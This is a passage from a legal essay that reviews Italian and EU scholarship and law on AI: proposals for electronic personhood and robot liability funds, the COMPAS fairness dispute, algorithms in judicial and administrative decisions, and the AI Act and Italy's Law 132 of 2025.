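Ruffolo calls this proposal naive in his 2022 essay. That is a little harsh, since Parliament had only asked the Commission to study it, but he has serious objections. One is that victims could recover less money. In a hypothetical case, a hospital robot with a €100,000 fund of its own causes a patient €800,000 of harm. Under existing law, a patient with a good claim against the manufacturer or the hospital can recover the full amount. If the robot alone were liable, the patient would receive €100,000 and bear the other €700,000. The companies behind the robot could limit their losses in advance by deciding how much to put in the fund.

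The patient loses money in this example because the robot is the only defendant. Ruffolo acknowledges that a robot's direct liability would not automatically exclude that of its producer, keeper or trainer. If they remained liable, the patient would be no worse off. The robot's fund might even help when nobody else was liable, for instance because the producer could not have discovered the defect. But an ordinary compensation fund would do this equally well without making the robot a legal person.

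Ruffolo also doubts that a machine can be at fault in the sense of Article 2043. Companies can be at fault because people act on their behalf, but an AI system has no such human basis. He reports that some writers, mostly in English, distinguish awareness from consciousness. In their view, a machine that chooses a chess move or steers a car towards a goal is aware of its behaviour, even if it is not conscious of itself.

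Negligence may be less of an obstacle than Ruffolo suggests because, as he notes himself, the law increasingly judges fault by external standards. A court could ask whether a car had braked when a careful driver would have, and ignore what went on inside it. He replies that this would distort fault-based liability into something close to strict liability.

His remaining objection is that the law would treat victims of identical harms differently, because a person would have to pay only if at fault, while a machine might have to pay regardless. This is the weakest of his arguments, since the law already makes such distinctions. A cyclist knocked down by a jogger must prove that the jogger was at fault, but one knocked down by a dog need not prove that its owner was.

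### The Roman slave and his fund

Ruffolo compares the electronic person with the Roman slave. A slave was property, but he could run a business for his master and receive a *peculium*, a separate fund for that purpose. A robot with assets of its own would be in a similar position. Ruffolo argues that people harmed by a slave or a robot are better protected when an owner or another responsible person has to pay than when compensation depends on such a fund.

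He also uses slavery to show that legal status can change gradually. Roman jurists did not treat a slave's child as a "fruit" of property, as they did a lamb born into a flock, so the child belonged to the slave's owner, not to someone with a temporary right to use the slave. Later the law restricted the master's power of life and death. Animals today are in a comparable position, because they remain property but the law protects them as sentient beings.

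The *peculium* is less relevant to accidents than the comparison implies. In Roman law it mainly limited the master's liability for debts from the slave's business dealings. When a slave injured someone, the master generally had to pay or hand over the slave. A modern *peculium* would therefore be better suited to software that makes contracts than to a car that injures people. The book *Diritto romano e intelligenza artificiale* likewise places the "digital *peculium*" under contractual liability. Its section headings also call the analogy between slaves and AI "overused" and describe the slave as a *persona*. If the slave already counted as a person in some sense, his history is a less suitable model for a thing that gradually becomes a person.

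### Protections for the machine

Ruffolo is more interested in what people might owe to machines. In the abstract of *Il problema della “personalità elettronica”*, an article from April 2020, Ruffolo (2020) writes that the duties of an electronic person are often overestimated and that the protections it might need are "far more relevant".

People disagree about what would entitle a machine to protection. Many would require self-awareness, and perhaps emotion too. Ruffolo suspects that they are judging machines by a human standard, since a non-human intelligence could differ from ours without being inferior. He also thinks a machine that thinks may be easier to build than one that feels.

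He looks for an alternative in Teubner's work on "digital employees". For Teubner, software agents are flows of information, and so are companies. They become persons, or partial persons, when they acquire a social identity through communication and others actually attribute to them a capacity to act. The agent's inner life is irrelevant, but the law must also supply rules of organisation, for example on whom the agent represents.

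Others have developed similar ideas. De Bona's *Verso la tutela giuridica dei sistemi intelligenti. Prospettive critiche della soggettività robotica* (2022) also ties the status of an autonomous agent to deciding and communicating. Farina (2021) suggests dividing legal status into separate elements, which would allow "attenuated" electronic personalities with intermediate levels of protection.

Teubner's test makes sense for deciding whether software can conclude a contract or who is liable for its actions. It is less convincing as a reason to protect the software, because an agent can negotiate fluently without having any interests of its own. Companies have rights, but those rights serve the interests of people. Ruffolo's own comparisons also count against this use of the test. Animals gained protection because they are sentient, and slaves because they were human, not because either could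 communicate decisions. Conversational AI systems already decide and communicate, so the test would cover a vast number of them without showing that any needs protection.

Ruffolo sets a higher threshold for electronic personality than fluent conversation. He writes that if AI developed into general intelligence, society would feel an ethical duty to recognise it as having some form of personality, perhaps only a partial one. In return, people could expect the machine to behave "morally". This "moral machine" is the "ethical machine" of his liability theory, so it only has to obey the law and need not understand it. A translation program can order words correctly without grasping their meaning, and a machine can learn traffic rules from examples in much the same way. He adds that legal rules and algorithms share the same structure, "if this, then that".

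Having a machine obey the law works for speed limits but less well for a duty to take reasonable care, where somebody has to decide what is reasonable. Ruffolo himself asks whether a machine can choose between values, but obedience to law does not settle that question.

The final part of the 2022 essay calls for a perspective that is "human-centred but not anthropocentric". This perspective puts human safety first but accepts that an intelligence could deserve protection, or even the dignity of a person, without resembling ours. Ruffolo would allow courts to stop, modify or delete a dangerous machine even if it was not at fault. He would also consider criminal or administrative penalties for machines without fault, although a human being normally cannot be punished that way.

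These two halves are hard to reconcile if the machine is a person, and on the last page Ruffolo even refers to "anthropocentric primacy". They fit together better if its status resembles that of a dog, which the law protects from cruelty but the authorities may put down if it is dangerous. He also thinks such orders would be useful now, while machines are still things, and that courts could direct them at the owner or whoever else is liable.

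### Moro and the legal fiction

Part I of the 2020 book also discusses these questions, in a chapter by Paolo Moro, a legal philosopher at Padua. *Macchine come noi* ("Machines like us") examines the nature and limits of robot subjectivity. It covers intelligent, moral and emotional machines, and then machines that lack awareness. According to Ruffolo, Moro concludes by asking whether a new generation of rights and duties is emerging for both human persons and "artificial subjectivities".

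Moro (2026), in *Persona elettronica. Una finzione giuridica per l’intelligenza artificiale*, returns to the same themes. He criticises the superficial humanising of machines and finds comparisons between AI and human consciousness difficult in both theory and practice. He still asks whether, and how far, advanced systems might qualify as electronic persons, but he describes that status as a legal fiction, meaning something treated as true for a particular legal purpose without any claim that it is true. Defending the fiction therefore requires explaining its purpose, not proving that the machine has a mind. If the purpose is to compensate victims, Ruffolo's point about the robot's small assets remains a good objection.

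The Parliament soon lost interest in the idea. In an October 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI, it said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality or to completely revise well-functioning liability rules, and asked for specific adjustments instead. Fanetti reported in 2022 that the EU institutions had abandoned electronic personality and that, apart from a few symbolic gestures, no law anywhere had made a robot a person. Scholars still disagree about the idea, and Ferro rejects it.

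Neither EU nor Italian law has moved towards electronic personality since. The 2024 product liability directive places liability on businesses, and Moro observes that the AI Act omits the electronic person. Italy's AI statute, Law 132 of 2025, goes in almost the opposite direction. It promotes the use of AI in an "anthropocentric dimension", a word Ruffolo had tried to avoid, and it amended the copyright statute to specify that protected works must be of *human* ingenuity.

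## Whether algorithms may decide, and who should regulate them

Software can affect people's rights without being a legal person. It already helps banks assess borrowers and employers choose candidates, and in the United States it helps judges estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The 2020 book deals with such decisions mainly in Part I, on ethics, and Part IV, on public law and the courts. These parts focus less on compensation after an accident than on what a machine may decide, and several contributors are more willing than Ruffolo to call for new rules.

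### How past data can produce unequal treatment

In the last chapter of Part I, *Le decisioni algoritmiche tra etica e diritto*, Sartor and Lagioia (2020), two specialists in law and computing, explain how machines learn from data and then discuss fairness and discrimination. A year later, they devoted a lecture, *Il sistema COMPAS*, to the best-known case (Lagioia and Sartor, 2021).

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It draws on a defendant's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire, which does not ask about race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica checked its scores against whether defendants in one Florida county reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the program had rated about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, but about 24% of white defendants. *Algoritmi Equi* (Loi 2023) recounts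 that the company that sells COMPAS replied with a different statistical measure, by which the predictions were equally accurate for both groups.

Both sides could be right, as these invented figures show:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 100 | 100 |
| Later rearrested | 50 | 40 |
| Rated high risk | 60, of whom 40 rearrested | 36, of whom 24 rearrested |
| Rated low risk | 40, of whom 10 rearrested | 64, of whom 16 rearrested |
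| Rated high risk among those never rearrested | 20 of 50 (40%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |

A high-risk rating is correct two times in three in both groups, and a low-risk rating three times in four. Yet among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are twice as likely to have been rated high-risk as those in group B. This happens because the groups have different rearrest rates. As long as those rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no programmer can make the ratings equally reliable for both groups and also equalise the rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and that decision is as much legal and political as technical.

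The data are a further problem because they record arrests, not offences. If the police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, they will arrest more of its members for the same conduct, and the program will attribute the difference to the residents. Palmirani, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *Il diritto digitale*, point out that data may be unbiased for one problem and distorted for another. Arrest records may accurately show what the police did, but they are a less reliable measure of how dangerous someone is.

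European equality law already prohibits many apparently neutral criteria that disadvantage a protected group without good reason, and a court can apply that prohibition to software as written. But victims have difficulty detecting this discrimination, because a rejected applicant sees only one refusal and not the pattern across thousands of cases. The prohibition is therefore of limited use unless somebody has a duty to test the system and keep records.

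### Reasons, risk scores and the criminal trial

Roberto Bichi, then president of the Milan court, starts from the judge's duty to explain. He writes in one heading that "to decide is to give reasons", and in another that the reasons given in the individual case are the foundation of jurisdiction. Article 111 of the Italian constitution requires reasons for every judicial decision. The losing party needs them to appeal, so an accurate but unexplained result would not be enough. Bichi also criticises secrecy and the lack of control over algorithms, and ends by favouring a "weak", collaborative AI.

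Bichi's objection still holds for machines that decide, even though language models can now write a fluent judgment with reasons. Ruffolo, who quotes Bichi on this point, conceded in 2021 that such reasons would imitate a human explanation without revealing how the machine had reached its result. Human judges also sometimes reach a conclusion first and justify it afterwards. But a judge who finds that the reasons do not hold up has to change the conclusion, whereas a program that merely writes up a result can produce plausible reasons for almost anything. The objection has less force against machines that help a judge find and test arguments.

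Vittorio Manes, a criminal lawyer at Bologna, tests the use of algorithms against several constitutional guarantees. Suppose that an Italian court relied on a risk score when deciding how long to imprison a burglar:

- The score might repeat past inequalities, contrary to the principle of equality.
- Parliament is supposed to set the criteria for restricting liberty, but the real criteria might be in a company's code.
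- Criminal responsibility is personal and concerns what the defendant did, whereas the score reflects how similar people behaved.
- The defence could not properly challenge a formula that the company kept secret.
- A defendant who chose to remain silent might still contribute to the case against him through data collected elsewhere.

Manes accepts the algorithm only as support for the judge's decision. Even that may allow too much, because a score that the judge is free to ignore can still influence the sentence. Better data could reduce bias and publication could end secrecy, but the third objection is the most fundamental because even a perfectly fair and open score would still describe a group of people.

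Italian law already placed some limits on decisions by algorithms. Article 220 of the 1988 Code of Criminal Procedure bars expert evidence on a defendant's character or tendency to offend, except when a court is enforcing a sentence or a security measure. Its drafters had psychologists and criminologists in mind, but a court could apply the same prohibition to software. A 2018 decree on police and criminal data also forbids harmful decisions based solely on automated processing unless a specific law authorises them.

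These rules give less protection before a trial begins. Paola Severino, a criminal lawyer and former justice minister, covers algorithmic crime prevention separately from risk-assessment tools used in the trial. The predictions may also differ in kind, as Insula Europea's *Lo stile oracolare degli algoritmi* (2024) distinguishes a person's risk of reoffending from the risk of crime in a particular area. When police use predictions about areas to decide where to patrol, the extra patrols produce more recorded crime, which can raise the next forecast for the same streets. These predictions are therefore less mild than they look. There is also no defendant yet, and so no defence lawyer to object, which is why prevention needs its own rules more than the trial does.

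### Teachers, posts and the Council of State

The strongest case for relying on existing law comes from public administration. After a school reform in 2015, the Italian education ministry used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts across the country. It sent some to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they had wanted, and nobody could explain why.

In 2018 the regional administrative court for Lazio held that software could not replace an official's own examination of a case. The Council of State was more favourable to automation in ruling 2270 of April 2019, accepting that software could suit large numbers of standardised decisions. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule like any other, so people must be able to know it, and judges must be able to review how the authority built it and what data it used. The Council found the procedure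 unlawful simply because it was impossible to understand how the ministry had assigned the posts.

Ruling 8472 of December 2019 set out three principles. People must be able to know and understand the algorithm, a human being must be able to check and correct its result, and the system must not discriminate. The court also rejected commercial secrecy as an excuse, because a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency this requires. The judges had no statute on AI and applied constitutional principles, ordinary administrative law and the EU's data protection rules. In 2023 the government, under powers delegated by parliament, wrote the three principles into the new public procurement code. The ruling is probably the best Italian example of evolutive interpretation dealing successfully with AI.

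Filippo Patroni Griffi, then president of the Council of State, wrote the 2020 chapter on administration and jurisdiction. He explained the limits he saw to algorithmic decisions in a 2022 conference paper, published in *Social Network, formazione del consenso, intelligenza artificiale* (Poggi, Fabrizzi and Savastano, 2023), a volume in memory of the constitutional lawyer Beniamino Caravita. Administrative judges often have to judge whether a decision was reasonable or proportionate, and Patroni Griffi doubted that much of this work could be transferred to an algorithm. Assigning teachers by rank and preference is largely a calculation, but deciding whether an order to demolish someone's house is proportionate is not. He also insisted that the judiciary must take part in designing any system it uses, because otherwise the decision would be the judge's in name only.

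### The machine as advocate general

*Giustizia predittiva e machina sapiens quale “ausiliario” del giudice umano* (Ruffolo, 2021) proposes giving a machine a role similar to that of an advocate general at the Court of Justice of the EU, at least in civil and administrative cases. An advocate general gives the judges an independent, reasoned opinion on how to decide a case, which they are free to reject. The machine would read the whole file, the legislation and earlier judgments, then draft a decision. The human judge would have to consider the draft and could depart from it only by explaining why.

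Ruffolo argues that human dignity requires a human being to make the final decision about another, however capable machines become. He also argues that critics compare the machine with an ideal judge, when real judges are overworked, often not specialists, and usually without qualified assistants. A machine reads every page and answers every claim. He cites experiments in which programs predicted the decisions of the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court better than teams of lawyers did.

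His other main reason is legal certainty. A statute normally applies only to the future, but a judgment that reinterprets the law applies to past events, so the people in that case may lose under a rule they could not have foreseen. Ruffolo thinks a draft based on existing law and precedent would expose arbitrary departures, which he calls "creative" case law, while leaving judges free to justify good ones, which he calls "evolutive".

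This distinction creates a problem for his own work on liability. A machine trained on Italian precedents would probably have predicted that carmaking is not a dangerous activity under Article 2050, because courts had traditionally said so. A judge who adopted Ruffolo's new reading would have to justify departing from the machine's draft, while one who rejected his reading could simply accept it. Ruffolo replies to critics that a self-learning system can also compare cases and take account of social data, so it need not just repeat past decisions. That may be true, but such a system helps legal certainty only if it stays fairly close to those decisions.

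Judges would also have to explain their decision only when they depart from the machine's draft. Ruffolo considers the objection that lazy judges would copy the draft, and answers that such judges already neglect their files. His answer overlooks conscientious judges with too many cases, who would save time by agreeing with the draft. Requiring judges to explain in their own words why they followed it would reduce the problem but use up some of the time saved.

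To address opacity, Ruffolo proposes that a public body approve the program before any court uses it. The supplier would disclose its code and training to that body in confidence, and the body would also handle later complaints of malfunction. The parties to a case would not take part, and Ruffolo considers their participation unnecessary because the human judge decides. He refers to the American case of Eric Loomis, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of COMPAS because the judge was not bound by it. But Loomis complained partly that he could not examine how the program had calculated his score. Official approval might show that a program is generally reliable without helping a litigant find a mistake in one draft. The proposal also fits poorly with the Council of State's view of commercial secrecy.

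In a 2021 article that Poggi and colleagues reprint, Caravita proposed a more cautious version of Ruffolo's idea, in which a human advocate general would prepare the opinion with the machine's help. He would vary the machine's role by type of case. In repetitive disputes, such as evictions or traffic accidents, it could supply the basis of the decision, and the judge might only have to check the reasoning and sign. In cases that depend mainly on technical assessments, the judge would question the machine at set stages, much as courts now question experts.

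Caravita cites American research on breast cancer to show the value of collaboration between humans and AI. The best doctors made 3.5 errors per 100 diagnoses and the best AI systems 7.5, but doctors using AI made only 0.5. The comparison is encouraging for research and technical evidence but less useful for judgment itself, because no test can show whether a contract term was fair in the way a laboratory can establish whether a patient had cancer.

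### Who should make the rules

Caravita's chapter in the 2020 book, which Poggi and colleagues reprint in an updated version, contains the clearest demand for new regulation. He thinks digital technology threatens the state's capacity to regulate more than it threatens individual freedom, which it can also increase. Data cross borders, and companies can ignore national authority. He considers a global agreement unrealistic, so he turns to the EU, whose 440 million inhabitants give it enough weight to negotiate with the largest companies.

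Caravita accepts that self-regulation has some use, since a company that loses its users' trust may lose its users, but he calls it a "myth" that this is enough. In December 2019 a Rome court ordered Facebook to restore the page of CasaPound, a far-right movement. Caravita dislikes the movement's politics but does not want a private company to decide at its own discretion who can take part in public debate. He also suggests a higher rate of value-added tax on the circulation of data and common European rules on taxing internet companies, neither of which a court could introduce by interpretation.

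He argues that somebody must be able to review an algorithm's rules, not just see them. A lawyer should be able to ask whether the designers identified the right problem, whether the program followed its rules, and whether the data suited the purpose. His example is a self-driving car that hits a person in a wheelchair because its training images included no wheelchair users. He leaves compensation for that accident to private law and refers readers to Ruffolo's earlier volume. However, he ends his 2021 article by asking whether Italy needs a general *lex robotica* covering liability, contracts, data and much else. Ruffolo had used the same phrase in 2017 for a programme based mainly on interpretation.

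Angelo Maria Petroni, a philosopher of science, objects in his preface to the reprint that heavy regulation shrinks the market, and that the EU is betting foreign companies will accept its standards in order to sell there. He would leave basic research free and regulate only applications. The distinction is sensible, but it is harder to maintain when a company releases its research model to the public within weeks.

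Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher at Turin, seeks a "middle-out approach" between legislation from above and self-regulation from below. Under the EU's data protection regulation, for example, legislators set principles, organisations choose suitable measures and must be able to show that they comply, and public authorities supervise them. This arrangement copes better with changing technology than a detailed statute and gives companies less freedom than a voluntary code, but it depends on somebody completing the middle layer of standards and checks.

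Ethical recommendations, which the book calls techno-ethics, are among the softer forms of regulation. Lorenzo d'Avack, then president of Italy's National Bioethics Committee, opens the book with a chapter on the power of science, big data, algorithms and robots, and devotes about seven pages to such recommendations. They can influence designers before a legislature acts, but until they become techno-law, a person injured or rejected by an AI system cannot enforce them in court.

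Amidei's chapter on EU governance shows the Union at the same stage. He covers the precautionary principle, the existing rules for sectors such as medical devices and vehicles, and the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The guidelines were voluntary and set seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency, fairness and accountability. Amidei presents them as part of a search for solutions "upstream", before harm occurs.

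His chapter on product liability helps to reconcile these authors with Ruffolo by separating "issues of permittance" (whether a product may be on the market) from "issues of liability" (who pays if it causes harm). A court can stretch an old liability rule after an accident, but it cannot easily create a system of advance testing, registration and inspection for products that have not yet harmed anyone. One can therefore prefer interpreting existing rules in civil liability and still want legislation on which systems companies may sell and public bodies may use.

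### The AI Act and Italy's Law 132

The EU's AI Act of 2024 turned much of this upstream approach into binding law. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. A tool that also uses a person's criminal record, as COMPAS does, would probably not be banned, but the Act would treat it as high-risk. Crime forecasts for areas are generally not banned either, although they can reinforce themselves in the way described above.

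Systems that help judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, are also high-risk, but systems for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, are not. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is the main danger in Ruffolo's proposal. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

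Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as justice and policing, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. The delay shows the weak point of a middle-out approach, because the legislature had set the requirements but much of the practical detail was still missing.

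Italy's Law 132 of 2025 is shorter and more categorical. Article 15 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting judicial measures. Bichi and Manes take a similar position. Until the AI Act fully applies, the Ministry of Justice must authorise AI systems for the ordinary courts, which resembles Ruffolo's official approval. The AI Act is less strict about authorisation, since it generally lets providers of systems for the courts assess their own compliance.

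Article 14 allows public administrations to use AI only to support decisions for which a human official remains solely responsible. People must be able to know how the system works and trace its use. The restriction to a supporting role is stricter than the Council of State's ruling of April 2019, which had welcomed automation for repetitive decisions. Article 14 does not specify how closely the official must examine each result, so the principles from the teachers' cases still matter when an official merely approves what the software proposes.

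Caravita's plan for repetitive court cases raises the same difficulty. A judge who checks and signs a machine's draft has formally made the decision, but if the judge signs two hundred drafts in a morning, they have hardly assessed the facts and evidence as Article 15 requires. Ruffolo's advisory machine is easier to reconcile with the law because the judge can reject its opinion. The ministry could authorise judges to use such a tool voluntarily, but parliament would have to amend the rules of procedure to make them consult it and explain any disagreement.
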